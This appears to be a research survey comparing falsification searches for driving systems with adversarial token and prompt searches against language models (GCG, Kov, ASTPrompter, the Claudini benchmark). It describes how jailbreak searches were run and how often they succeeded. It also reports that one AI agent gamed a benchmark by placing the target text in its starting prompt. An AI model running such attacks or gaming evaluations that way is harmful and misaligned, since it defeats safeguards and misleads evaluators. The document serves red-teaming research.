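Most published comparisons come from people introducing one of the methods. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test or verify systems combining software and physical machines, is an exception. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools with uniform random search. Each tool had ten runs per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per run. The teams ran the tools on their own computers and submitted the inputs they found. An organiser replayed these inputs where the checking software allowed it.

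Three of the tools use methods that earlier sections describe:

- **CRLFal** uses reinforcement learning. One neural network proposes the next input, such as a throttle and brake setting, from the system's current output, and a second network estimates how well that choice will turn out. After each step, a monitor calculates how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation, and this becomes the reward. The agent therefore gets feedback before the run is over.
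- **ForeSee** combines tree search with CMA-ES. Its tree represents the parts of the requirement, whereas the tree in adaptive stress testing represents sequences of disturbances. The search picks one part of the requirement, and CMA-ES then tries to violate that part. This avoids comparing a margin in engine revolutions with a margin in road speed, where the larger numbers could drown out the smaller ones.
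- **ConBO-LS** uses Bayesian optimization. It joins all the requirements for a model into one and tries to violate the combination. Each time it violates a requirement, it drops that requirement and continues with the others. The first 100 trials are a sample of the whole space, and only later trials use the Gaussian process.

The requirements come from several simulated systems. The AT requirements concern a car with an automatic gearbox, and the search controls the car's throttle and brake. AT1 is the speed limit from the earlier robustness example. The CC requirements concern five cars in a row, where the search controls the first car and the others follow automatically.

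The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the published mean number of simulations. All results are for the version of the competition with a fixed input format, in which throttle and brake can change only at set times.

| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal | ForeSee | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed stays below 120 | 0 | 10; 30.7 | 8; 472.6 | 5; 1,131.7 |
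| AT2: engine speed stays below 4,750 | 10; 18.8 | 10; 20.7 | 7; 52.4 | 10; 13.7 |
| AT6b: limited road speed at low engine speed | 10; 472.2 | 10; 53.3 | 10; 252.4 | 6; 782.2 |
| CC2: last gap regularly reaches 15 | 10; 12.4 | 10; 4.2 | 0 | 10; 14.8 |
| CC4: last gap regularly stays at 8 or more for 5 seconds | 0 | 8; 43.6 | 8; 522.8 | 1; 1,387.3 |
| CCx: every gap stays above 7.5 | 6; 396.7 | 10; 39.8 | 10; 102.3 | 10; 244.2 |

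On AT1, random search found no violations in 15,000 simulations over ten runs, while CRLFal, which guides its search, needed about 31 simulations per run to find one. The violation requires nearly full throttle throughout, which random settings almost never produce.

Many of the other requirements are too easy to show a difference between the methods. Random search succeeded in all ten runs on 15 of the 29 requirements in this version of the competition. On AT2, it needed 18.8 simulations on average, compared with 20.7 for CRLFal and 13.7 for ConBO-LS. These averages are indistinguishable, because the number of random trials before a first failure has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, which makes an average over ten runs uncertain by about a third. ConBO-LS also usually found its failures on the easy requirements within its first 100 trials, before the Gaussian process had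 any influence.

Guided search also did worse than random search in some cases. On CC2, random search found a failure after about 12 simulations, while ForeSee found none in ten runs. On AT2, three of ForeSee's runs missed a failure that random search found within 19 simulations on average. Adding a small share of random trials to a guided search would reduce the risk of such misses and use little of the budget.

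### What makes the competition uneven

Khandait and colleagues rightly do not name a winner. Their mean simulation counts leave out failed runs, so a tool that succeeds rarely but quickly would look efficient. Dividing all simulations by the number of successes corrects for this. ForeSee's eight successful runs on AT1 used about 3,781 simulations. If its two failed runs used the full 1,500 each, ForeSee needed 848 simulations per success instead of 473.

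ConBO-LS's published mean of 1,131.7 simulations apparently includes the runs that found no failure. The five successful runs alone can't have that mean, because their simulation counts would have to add up to 5,658.5, which isn't a whole number, but all ten runs can. If each of the five unsuccessful runs counts as 1,500 simulations, the successful runs averaged 763, and ConBO-LS used 2,263 simulations per success. The result on CC4 supports this reading, since a single successful run can't have a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500. On that reading, ConBO-LS found its one failure on CC4 after 373 simulations.

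The tools also had different budgets. ConBO-LS had 1,500 simulations to cover all of a model's requirements, so on the gearbox model it searched for ten kinds of failure at once while the others searched for one. Each CRLFal run had only 100 simulations. This makes CRLFal's results more impressive, and its two failed runs on CC4 might have succeeded with a larger budget. But it also meant that CRLFal's mean could not exceed 100, whereas a ForeSee run that succeeded after 1,400 simulations raised ForeSee's mean.

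ConBO-LS's results on AT1 are therefore weak evidence about Bayesian optimization in general. Part-X, a second tool in the competition that relies on Gaussian processes, divides the input space into boxes and fits a separate process in each. With a limit of 2,000 simulations and one requirement at a time, it found a violation of AT1 in all ten runs, after 30.5 simulations on average. This is practically the same result as CRLFal's, even though Part-X comes from the same toolbox as ConBO-LS. How a team sets up a search can matter more than which family of methods it uses.

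Some teams adapted their tools to each problem. For ATheNA, engineers studied each model and wrote a score by hand to steer the search towards likely failures. The score for AT1 rewards high throttle and little braking. FlexiFal's team chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error. The results don't include the simulations and working hours used for this tuning. Even with its handwritten score, ATheNA found no failure on AT1 in any of its ten runs.

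Differences in set-up can look like differences between search methods. On AFC27, a requirement for an engine's fuel controller, ForeSee needed 2.5 simulations on average, while random search failed in all ten runs. The input consists of 11 numbers, and for that size CMA-ES, the optimizer ForeSee uses, runs 11 trials by default before it adjusts anything. ForeSee therefore succeeded before its search had adjusted anything, so its advantage must come from its starting points or from the way its team connected the simulator.

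Ten runs are also too few to show that ForeSee is better than ConBO-LS on AT1. Eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, and five with a rate from 19% to 81%. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that ForeSee succeeded in only five runs on AT1 a year earlier, and the tool's description hasn't changed since. The 2025 competition also included FReaK, which learns a simplified model of the system's motion and uses a solver to compute the worst input for that model. FReaK found a violation of AT1 in every run, after 4.5 simulations on average, but it wasn't entered in 2026, so CRLFal's lead over the conventional tools depends partly on which tools were entered. The 2026 competition also included GLLMPro, which uses a language model to propose inputs from a written description of the problem.

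Comparing the tools by running time might give different results. On AT2, Part-X spent only about half its running time on simulation and the rest on its own calculations, while on CC4 simulation took 94.5% of the time. The organisers want to report this share for all tools again once they have agreed on how to define it. Until then, the competition results show which tools need few simulations, but an engineer with a fast simulator still has to measure the overhead.

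### Equal computation for searches over tokens

Token searches lack a competition of this kind, but *Claudini* compares 33 published methods on the same task with the same amount of computation. The task is similar to the quotation example. Each method must find 15 tokens that make an open model print a given sequence of ten random tokens. A random sequence has no meaning or familiar continuation that a method could exploit, so the result depends on how well the method minimises the loss.

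Each run had a budget of 10¹⁷ floating-point operations. A forward pass through a model with 7 billion parameters on 25 tokens of text takes 2 · 7 × 10⁹ · 25 = 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations, so the budget allows about 286,000 forward passes. That is slightly more than the 256,000 evaluations in a default GCG run. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the same budget allows a million passes.

The researchers also tuned the settings of 25 methods, using 100 trials for each, and had AI agents write new methods. An agent could read the code and results of the existing methods, write a variant, test it and try again. The table gives the average loss over five models for some of the methods.

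| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Best methods written by an AI agent | 1.85 |
| Best published method after tuning (I-GCG) | 2.51 |
| Best published method without tuning (I-GCG-LSGM) | 3.23 |
| GCG after tuning | 3.26 |
| GCG | 4.43 |
| ADC, a continuous relaxation | 4.47 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 |
| Best gradient-free method | 10.51 |
| GBDA, an older relaxation | 11.01 |

The losses are apparently averages per token, since a model that considered all 32,000 tokens of a vocabulary equally likely would have a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 for the whole sequence, and no method's loss is near 104. If so, a loss of 1.85 corresponds to a typical probability of 16% for each correct token, 2.51 to 8%, and 4.43 to about 1%. Even the best methods were therefore far from forcing the model to produce every sequence.

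Tuning alone made GCG perform almost as well as the best untuned method. Much of the progress that later papers report over GCG could therefore come from better settings, and researchers need to compare a new method with a tuned baseline to rule this out.

In the benchmark, the relaxation method GBDA still did far worse than GCG with equal computation. Its failure in the 2023 comparison therefore can't be explained by the much smaller budget that relaxations had there. Gradient-free methods also did poorly in the benchmark, which is evidence in favour of gradients but not a clean test, because these methods differ from GCG in more than the source of their proposals. Some also ran without parts designed for other tasks, such as carefully written starting prompts.

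The methods written by agents had the lowest average loss, but other methods did better on some models. On Llama-2, tuned GCG reached 3.05, while the better of the two top agent-written methods reached 4.17. On Gemma-2-2B, the original ADC reached 0.27, while the better of those two reached 0.67. Most of the agents' progress came from combining existing methods and adjusting their settings. Their few new ideas were mostly ways of escaping local minima, such as changing part of the prompt when the loss stops falling. Access to existing methods was important. On one model, an agent reduced the loss on its development targets to 0.12 when it started with the full collection, but only to 2.12 when it started with GCG alone.

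The budget covers each run of a method but not the computation used to develop it. The winning agent ran 100 experiments with five target sequences each, which is about 500 full searches, plus the computation needed to run the agent itself. If a tester then uses the finished method for 500 searches, the total computation per search is at least twice the budgeted amount. Tuning the older methods also took a lot of computation, but on a single model, whereas the agent developed its methods on three. The new methods also did well on the two models that neither the tuning nor the agent had used, so developing on more models can't explain the whole gap.

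One agent exploited a loophole by putting the target in its starting prompt, which was possible because the prompt is longer than the target. The researchers excluded that variant from the main comparison.

None of these units measures the effort of human attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that people succeeded more consistently than gradient-based, learned or search-based attackers.

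### What an exhausted budget shows

When a search finds no failure, the system may have none or the search may have missed them. For random search, the earlier formula limits how much of the input space could still fail. If n random trials all pass, the failing share is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That bound is 0.2% for 1,500 trials and 0.02% for the 15,000 trials on each of AT1 and CC4.

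The formula doesn't work for a guided search, because the trials in such a search aren't independent draws from the whole space. If ForeSee's ten failed runs on CC2 used their full budgets, they contained 15,000 simulations without a violation, and the formula would put the failing share of the space below 0.02%. But random search found a failure after 12.4 trials on average, so the share is about 8%, or 400 times that limit.

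A tester can still learn something from a failed guided search if its success rate on similar problems is known. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the system has a failure of the kind in question, and let s be the probability that the search finds such a failure if it exists. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that there is a failure falls to

q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

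With q = 50% and s = 80%, the result is 17%. With s = 10%, it is 47%, so the tester has learned almost nothing from the search. The least reliable input is s, because it comes from problems where somebody found a failure, and the remaining failures may be harder to find. Similarly, an attacker's success rate on older language models may be far too optimistic for a new one.

Part-X tries to get a statement about the whole space from a guided search. A later version, *Part-X* (2023), proposes that engineers keep adding tests until the probability of undiscovered failures is low enough. In the method that Pedrielli and colleagues describe, the program starts with the whole input space as one box and repeats these steps:

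1. It runs trials in the box, fits a Gaussian process to their robustness and chooses further trials by expected improvement.
2. It estimates the lowest and highest robustness that are plausible anywhere in the box.
3. If even the lowest value is above zero, it labels the box as satisfying the requirement. If even the highest is below zero, it labels the box as violating it.
4. If neither is true, it cuts the box into smaller ones and continues with those.

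Later trials can change a label. The final estimate of the failing volume is the total volume of the violating boxes divided by the volume of the whole space.

On CC4, Part-X found no failure in ten runs, and the competition report gives an upper bound of exactly zero for the failing volume, at 95% confidence. But CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations of the same requirement in eight of ten runs, and the organisers' check confirmed these failures.

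Both results can come from tools that worked as designed, because the failing region can be a tiny part of the input space. In CC4, throttle and brake each take 20 values, so the input has 40 dimensions. If a failure required each of the 40 values to lie in a particular half of its range, the failing region would occupy 2⁻⁴⁰ of the space, or about one part in a trillion. CRLFal doesn't have to hit such a region by chance, because it learns which inputs lead towards a violation.

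Part-X had little chance of isolating a region that small. Its settings required at least 20 trials for each Gaussian process, so 2,000 trials could support at most 100 boxes. Halving each of the 40 ranges once would produce about a trillion boxes. A typical box was therefore huge compared with the failing region, and a few dozen trials inside it could all look safe. If that happened in every box, Part-X would label none of them as violating and would estimate the failing volume as zero. If all ten runs gave zero, an interval based on the variation between them would have zero width. The competition report doesn't explain how the bounds were computed, but this would account for the printed number.

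Part-X can report an upper bound of zero even when it has found failures. On CCx, it found violations in all ten runs, and the upper bound was again zero. The same happened on AT52, a requirement about changing gear. One violating trial isn't enough for Part-X to label a large box as violating, so the trial can leave the volume estimate unchanged.

Nor does the zero follow from the guarantee in Pedrielli and colleagues' theory. That guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − α, the share of a box that contradicts its label is at most

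(ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n

where n is the number of trials in the box and p is a probability that comes from the Gaussian process. This expression is never zero. With α = 0.05 and 40 trials, it is at least 28%. Even with all 2,000 trials in one box it would be about 1%, whereas 2,000 random trials without a failure give a bound of 0.15%. The theory also assumes that the length scales of the Gaussian process are known, but in practice the software has to estimate them from the same few trials.

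The random trials show that the failing volume for CC4 is probably below 0.02%, but not that it is zero. If the robustness changes continuously around the failing inputs that CRLFal found, the volume is above zero, because small changes to those inputs would still violate the requirement.

A failure that occupies a small volume of the input space can still be common in use. Measuring by volume gives every combination of inputs equal weight, but real drivers choose some inputs more often than others. Keeping the throttle fully open for 20 seconds is a tiny part of the input space for AT1, yet a driver joining a motorway might do it every day. To estimate how often a system will fail, an engineer has to weight the inputs by how often they occur, as adaptive stress testing does with its disturbances.

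## Which properties of the input space favour which method

In the falsification competition, random search found no failures on one requirement and beat a guided search on another. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search methods have the same average performance over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. A method that beats random search on cut-ins or prompts must therefore be using some structure in those problems.

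### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose there are only four cut-ins, with gaps of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m, and each one either passes or fails. That allows 16 patterns. Two methods start at 5 m and, if that trial fails, have one more trial to find a second failure. One tries the neighbouring gap, 10 m, and the other tries the most distant, 20 m. The 5 m trial fails in eight patterns. Each method finds a second failure in four of those, so they tie.

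A real car's failures would probably occur over an unbroken range of gaps. Four of the eight patterns fit that description, and the 10 m trial fails in three of them and the 20 m trial in one. In the other four patterns, the 10 m trial fails in one and the 20 m trial in three. The neighbour method therefore gains as much on the realistic patterns as it loses on patterns that a car would hardly ever produce.

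The theorem requires the sets of inputs and scores to be finite, which is always true on a digital computer. Only distinct trials count, so a method gets no penalty for repeating itself. Performance must depend only on the scores found, and every possible assignment of scores to inputs gets equal weight. Wolpert and Macready show that the result also holds under some other weightings, for example if the scores are fixed and chance decides which input gets which score. So if someone shuffled a simulator's scores among all the cut-ins, random search would do as well as before, and every other method would on average drop to the same level, losing what it had gained from structure.

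The theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally good at testing cars or chatbots, because real scores aren't shuffled. Even when two methods have equal averages, one can do much better on a few problems and slightly worse on many. The theorem also doesn't cover computing time or methods that get more than a score from each trial. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound because it uses the scores of partial solutions. By the same reasoning, the theorem doesn't cover methods that use gradients or the state of a simulator halfway through a run.

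They also warn that a problem's structure helps only if the engineer knows what it is and chooses a method that uses it.

### Whether near inputs score alike

Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES both depend on nearby inputs having similar scores. With the length scale of 20 m from the earlier example, the scores for gaps of 20 m and 19.5 m have a correlation of 0.9997, so one trial also gives information about cut-ins with similar gaps.

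For token strings, the obvious distance is the number of positions at which two strings differ. Two random strings of 20 tokens have only a 0.06% chance of matching at even one position. Almost every new random string would therefore be equally far from all earlier trials, and a Gaussian process that used this distance would predict the same average score for each such string.

Changing one token in a 20-token string leaves the other 19 in place, so small edits produce similar strings. Zhao and colleagues use this similarity in probe sampling. The candidates in a GCG step are so alike that a small model's agreement with the target model on a few of them is a good guide to the rest. Using a fixed agreement value for the whole search gave less speedup, because agreement changes as the prompt does. Token strings therefore suit searches that edit the current best string, but they offer little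 structure for a model of the whole space to use.

### How many inputs matter

The number of parameters that affect the score often matters more than the total number. In the six-parameter tests by Awasthi and colleagues, the vehicle's starting position within its lane had almost no effect on which scenarios failed.

Suppose that only the gap matters in the cut-in and that the car fails in a 2 m range of gaps somewhere between 0 and 60 m. A grid with three values for each of the five parameters takes 243 trials but tests only three different gaps, so it has about a 10% chance of hitting the range. Random search with 243 trials tests 243 different gaps and almost certainly hits it. A Gaussian process can do better still, because a very long length scale effectively removes a parameter that has no effect from the model.

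Prompts may also have few dimensions that matter. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, searched for better system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They argue that only a few choices matter in such a search: which instructions to include, how to arrange them and which examples to give. They also write that no method searches the raw space of tokens. That may be true of work on useful prompts, but GCG does search that space. In the quotation example, no known short list of choices could replace the 20 positions, so a method has to handle all of them.

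### Access to gradients

Gradients save more computation as the number of inputs grows. Without them, an engineer can estimate how the score responds to each parameter by changing one at a time. That takes six simulations for the five cut-in parameters and 601 for the crosswalk scene with 600 numbers. For the 20-token string, it would take roughly 640,000 forward passes, which GCG replaces with a gradient estimate.

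Driving simulators can supply gradients too. Awasthi and colleagues mention Waymax, a differentiable traffic simulator, and Corso and colleagues describe smooth approximations of robustness that would suit a gradient-based search. The switching rules in traffic models are one difficulty. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) traces jumps in a traffic model's score and gradient to such rules. When the jumps were small and affected only the gradient, a standard gradient-based optimizer still gave good results.

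If gradients are available for both systems, gradient search is easier in the cut-in scenario than in text, because it can change the scenario's continuous parameters in steps small enough for the gradient to predict their effect accurately.

### Price, speed and noise

Sorokin and colleagues needed about 28 seconds to run each cut-in in their realistic simulator. GCG needed 8.9 seconds for a step with 512 candidates on Llama-2-7B, or about 0.017 seconds per string. In two and a half hours, the simulator search can run 316 trials and GCG about 518,000. Spending a few seconds choosing each trial is worthwhile when there are only 316, which favours Bayesian optimization, while quick, crude proposals are better when there are half a million. These times depend on the set-up, though. A simplified simulator can run a cut-in in well under 28 seconds, and getting a long reply from a commercial model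 and then a judge's verdict on it can take far longer than 0.017 seconds.

Trials also differ in how repeatable they are. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in the realistic simulator CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning the same test may pass once and fail the next time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists variations in a neural controller's computing time and communication delays among the causes of flakiness. A language model's reply also varies when the program picks tokens at random. Calculating the loss in a token search involves no such sampling, so repeating it gives practically the same value.

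Suppose repeated runs of one cut-in give miss distances with a standard deviation of 1 m. Separating two cut-ins with true miss distances of 3 m and 3.5 m by two standard errors takes 32 runs of each, or half an hour in total at 28 seconds per run. Separating a prompt that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time takes about 180 replies to each. Comparing two strings by their loss takes one forward pass each.

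Noise favours methods that pool information from several trials, such as a Gaussian process with a noise term. A search that keeps only the best result will accumulate results that scored well by chance. Zhu and colleagues improved a mental-health chatbot's prompt over eight rounds of tests on users. In each round, they promoted the version with the highest measured next-day return rate if it beat the current one. Chaining the measured gains gave an improvement of 29.4%, which fell to 13.2% after a correction for lucky winners.

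### Graded and yes-or-no scores

If the score counted how many inputs already had the right value, a search could set them one at a time. For the cut-in, with ten levels for each of five parameters, it would need at most 50 trials instead of 100,000, or 2,000 times fewer. For the string, it would need at most 640,000 instead of 10⁹⁰, or about 10⁸⁴ times fewer. Real scores don't separate this neatly, because inputs interact, but the comparison shows how much more a search depends on a graded score when the space is large.

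A numeric score can fail to guide a search if it is the same for most inputs. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) points out that most driving scenarios have a criticality of exactly zero, so an optimizer that follows criticality has no slope to follow and is reduced to random sampling. The paper solves this by adding a second score that leads the search towards critical scenarios. In token searches, the likelihood of a target text provides the same guidance. If the tester sees only replies and the judge gives every refusal the lowest grade, the search again has no slope to follow.

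Researchers who study search landscapes call this flatness *neutrality*. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) distinguishes it from *ruggedness*, where neighbouring inputs have weakly related scores and a search can get trapped at one of many local optima. Neutrality favours random trials and methods that reward new behaviour, such as Go-Explore, while ruggedness favours restarts and large populations.

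### Order in time

Tree search and reinforcement learning can use what happens during a trial. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, discusses scenarios with a fixed list of parameters separately from those in which a parameter changes over time. Suppose the other driver in the cut-in makes 50 decisions, and after 25 of them the cars are dangerously close. If the simulator can save that situation, the search can try 100 different endings from it, each of which takes 25 steps instead of 50 and starts with the cars already close together.

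Step-by-step methods need feedback that arrives in stages, which both driving scenarios and conversations can provide. In a conversation, the target replies after every turn, so the attacker can respond to the reply or go back to an earlier turn and continue differently. A single prompt is also a sequence of tokens, but the target replies only after the last one, so the attacker has no intermediate feedback to react to.

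### A model of plausible inputs

An attacker model starts with a large advantage because, after training on ordinary text, it assigns almost no probability to most strings. The earlier estimate assumed ten reasonable choices per token, and limiting the search to fluent text reduced the 10⁹⁰ possible strings to 10²⁰.

Driving also has models of plausible inputs. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can learn the probabilities of disturbances from data. How useful such a model is depends mainly on the size of the space. With five parameters, it narrows the search relatively little. If it rules out 99% of the grid, 1,000 of 100,000 cut-ins remain. It can narrow the search far more for a sequence of 50 lateral speeds. If only two of the ten speeds are plausible at each step, about 10¹⁵ of 10⁵⁰ sequences remain.

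The drawback is that the search will rarely look at failures to which the model assigns low probability. An attacker that writes fluent English is unlikely to produce the kind of string that GCG finds. This may not matter to a developer concerned with ordinary users, but it does matter if someone is attacking the system on purpose.

### What follows from discreteness itself

Two of the main methods for text work for reasons unrelated to the discreteness of tokens. GCG works because developers have released the weights of some models. Without those weights it would have no gradient to follow, even though tokens would be just as discrete. Attacker models work because someone has already trained a model on an enormous amount of text. For strings in an invented code with no such model, a tester would have to start from nothing. Discreteness also isn't the reason a forward pass takes little compute.

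What discreteness does take away is the small step, and in this respect it is a handicap for gradient methods.

The choice of method also depends on whether the discrete values have an order. The number of lanes on a road is discrete but ordered, so a search can treat it as continuous and round the result. Token IDs have no useful order, which is much of the reason Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES are awkward to use on tokens. Driving parameters can also lack an order, which causes the same problem.

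### Driving scenarios with categories, jumps and separate regions

The lane-change scenario that Sorokin and colleagues used has 11 parameters. Most are continuous, such as the other vehicles' maximum speed, but some take only whole numbers, including the number of other vehicles (two to four), the number of lanes (two to five) and a random seed for the other vehicles' behaviour (0 to 99). The genetic algorithm mutates parameters by small amounts, but changing the seed from 40 to 41 presumably produces unrelated behaviour, just as consecutive token numbers can stand for unrelated text.

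Running a separate search for every combination works only when there are few categories. The lanes and vehicles have 12 combinations. The slow simulator ran 70 trials on average in six hours, so each combination would get about six trials, before counting the seed.

A small change in a continuous parameter can also make the score jump, as with lateral speed in the cut-in. *Mind the Jumps* (2025) describes similar jumps in spacecraft aerodynamics and manufacturing, and says that existing surrogate models perform poorly when a problem has both jumps and many dimensions.

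Failures may also lie in several separate regions. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) warns that an optimizer can miss some regions and suggests repeated runs from different starting points. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (2026) instead uses an evolutionary algorithm that divides its candidates into species to find several optima.

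A surrogate model that is accurate in one region can keep a search there, and a count of failures can hide this problem. When Sorokin and colleagues tested an emergency-braking scenario, the search with a surrogate model found more than twice as many failures as the search with the slow simulator alone. But when they grouped similar failures, the surrogate search had covered only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for the simulator search. In the cut-in scenario, the figures were 17% and 83%.

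### Measurements of smoothness

Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, points out that researchers apply sophisticated searches to prompts without first studying the landscape. Strings with few tokens in common can still have similar meanings, and embeddings of whole prompts place such strings close together. Zhu and colleagues used these embeddings to measure how quickly scores become unrelated with distance. For pairs of prompts at distance d, they computed half the average squared difference in accuracy, then fitted a curve in which the correlation between scores is

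ρ(d) = exp(−d/a)

Here d is the cosine distance, which is zero for embeddings that point in the same direction. A larger *range* a means a smoother landscape.

| Task | Range a | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula: writing financial formulas | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld: using simulated apps | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER: labelling financial terms | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

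Prompts with similar meanings tend to score alike, though how far this extends varies with the task. The measurement is a limited guide to failure search because it used only 58 to 96 prompts per task, all of which had ranked among the best in some round of a search, and the score was accuracy on useful work. The correlations also leave out measurement noise.

*Beyond Magic Words* reports that small paraphrases often change performance a lot. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.56 between neighbouring prompts' scores, because one prompt's score then explains only about 31% of the variance in its neighbour's.

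Ruggedness didn't predict which search would win. Formula and AppWorld are about equally rugged, but a team of agents that analysed errors did best on Formula and a genetic algorithm did best on AppWorld. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors in each task. But the winners beat the next-best search by only one percentage point on Formula (two of 200 questions) and 0.6 points on AppWorld (one of 168 tasks), so the difference may be due to chance.

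*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps failures on a 25 × 25 grid. A language model placed each prompt on the grid by rating how indirect its request was and how much authority its writer claimed. An archive search with 15,000 queries kept the prompt with the worst reply in each cell. Reply scores ranged from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse replies. On Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells scored above 0.5, forming an almost unbroken region of failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 did, with safe cells scattered among them. On GPT-5-Mini, none did. Munshi and colleagues make clear that any smoothness is over this grid or over embeddings, not over the number of changed tokens.

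The maps depend partly on the search method that produced them. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells, but only 18% of them scored above 0.5, compared with 64% for the archive search. A cell that looks safe in the middle of a failing region may be one where the search hadn't tried enough prompts. On GPT-5-Mini, the highest score was exactly 0.50 for every method tested, including random search. The judges may have given that score to some common kind of safe reply, which would leave a search with no score differences to follow.

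The evidence on driving is less direct. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether two simulators will agree on a scenario from the seven most similar scenarios, which should work well if similar scenarios behave alike. For emergency braking, 79% of its predictions of agreement were correct, but the simulators agreed on 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios overall, so this is hardly evidence that similar scenarios behave alike.

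### Predictions for methods moved across

The table compares the five-parameter cut-in with the 20-token string.

| Property | Cut-in | Token string | Methods it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near inputs score alike | Mostly, with some jumps | After small edits | Bayesian optimization, CMA-ES; local edits for strings |
| Few inputs matter | Often | No sign of it | Bayesian optimization with separate length scales |
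| Gradients | In differentiable simulators | With open weights | Gradient-guided search |
| Expensive trials | In realistic simulators | With long replies and paid judges | Bayesian optimization |
| Noisy trials | In some simulators | With judged replies, not with the loss | Gaussian process with a noise term, CMA-ES if the noise is moderate |
| Flat score | Far from any danger | When every reply is a refusal | Random trials, search for novelty |
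| Feedback during a trial | If the simulator reveals its state | Only in conversations | Tree search, reinforcement learning |
| Model of plausible inputs | From traffic data | From pretraining | Attacker models, sampling from a traffic model |

If these properties explain the differences between the two fields, they should also predict what happens when a method changes fields.

| Method and new use | Prediction |
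|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization on text | Little better than random if it compares strings position by position; useful if it compares meanings and each trial is expensive |
| CMA-ES on text | Poor if it has to round to tokens; better on a few numbers that control how a model writes |
| Tree search on text | More useful for conversations than for single prompts |
| Gradient-guided search on driving | Small savings with five parameters and large ones with hundreds, except where the score jumps |
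| A language model that proposes driving scenarios | Good at choosing road layouts and types of behaviour, poor at choosing between gaps of 19 m and 20 m |

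## What happens when a method is moved to the other kind of input

Most of the transfers between driving and text in this section worked at least partly, usually because researchers had added what the new input lacked, such as a way to measure the distance between prompts. This suggests that the kind of input alone doesn't decide which search methods work. The transfers also test the predictions in the last table, though some of the experiments are too small to support firm conclusions.

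### Tree search over token strings

Moss, first author on the flight-plan tests, later tried the same kind of search on language models. *Kov* (Moss, 2024) used Monte Carlo tree search to find eight tokens that make a closed model comply with a harmful request when added to it.

A target model replies only to a complete prompt, so each step in Kov's search tree edits one complete prompt into another. The prompt at every node can therefore have its own score.

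Kov nests one search inside another. The inner search runs on Vicuna-7B, an open surrogate model. It takes GCG steps with an extra loss term that favours natural text, and it uses a tree to explore several edits ahead, so it can accept a swap that helps only after later edits. The outer search sends the result to the closed model. The reward is the average rating that OpenAI's moderation tool gives the reply, which covers categories such as harassment and violence. The surrogate also estimates how promising each new node is, so the search doesn't need random rollouts on the closed model.

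On GPT-3.5, Kov succeeded on all five test requests, GCG on four, and the plain request on three. No method succeeded on GPT-4. Kov and GCG differ by only one request, which could easily be due to chance. Kov's lead over the plain request is also weak evidence, because if the method made no difference, the two failures in their ten combined results would both fall on the plain request 22% of the time.

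Moss stresses that Kov used only ten queries to the closed model, but that count leaves out the gradient calculations and the many forward passes on Vicuna. The reward is also questionable, because it comes from a moderation tool that rates how offensive a reply sounds, not whether the reply carries out the request.

The better evidence that the tree helps is that the inner search reached a lower loss on Vicuna than the same GCG variant without a tree. Part of that gain may come from extra computation, if one iteration of tree search contains several GCG steps. Kov doesn't compare conversations with single prompts, so the prediction that tree search would help more in conversations remains open. It does show that tree search can work over a series of edits instead of steps in time.

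### The reward for likely failures, applied to prompts

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are likely to occur. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, carried this goal over to prompts by training an attacker model with the reward

R = α · u(reply) + ζ · u(prompt and reply) + γ · log p(prompt) / length

Here u is the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and α, ζ and γ are weights. The second term catches exchanges whose parts are harmful only when read together. The target model assigns the probability p to the prompt as a continuation of the conversation.

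In driving, adaptive stress testing adds up the log-probabilities of all disturbances, so each additional unlikely step lowers a run's score. ASTPrompter divides the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities by the prompt's length, so a long prompt is penalized no more than a short one with equally likely tokens.

In training, the attacker writes two continuations of the same conversation, the target replies to each, and an update makes the attacker favor the continuation with the higher reward. The conversations start from harmless Reddit comments and run for three turns. The table shows results with Llama-3.1 8B as the target. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values mean more likely prompts.

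| Source of prompts | Unsafe replies | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts known to provoke toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, another trained attacker | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Prompts written by people | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untrained model | 2.6% | 3.07 |

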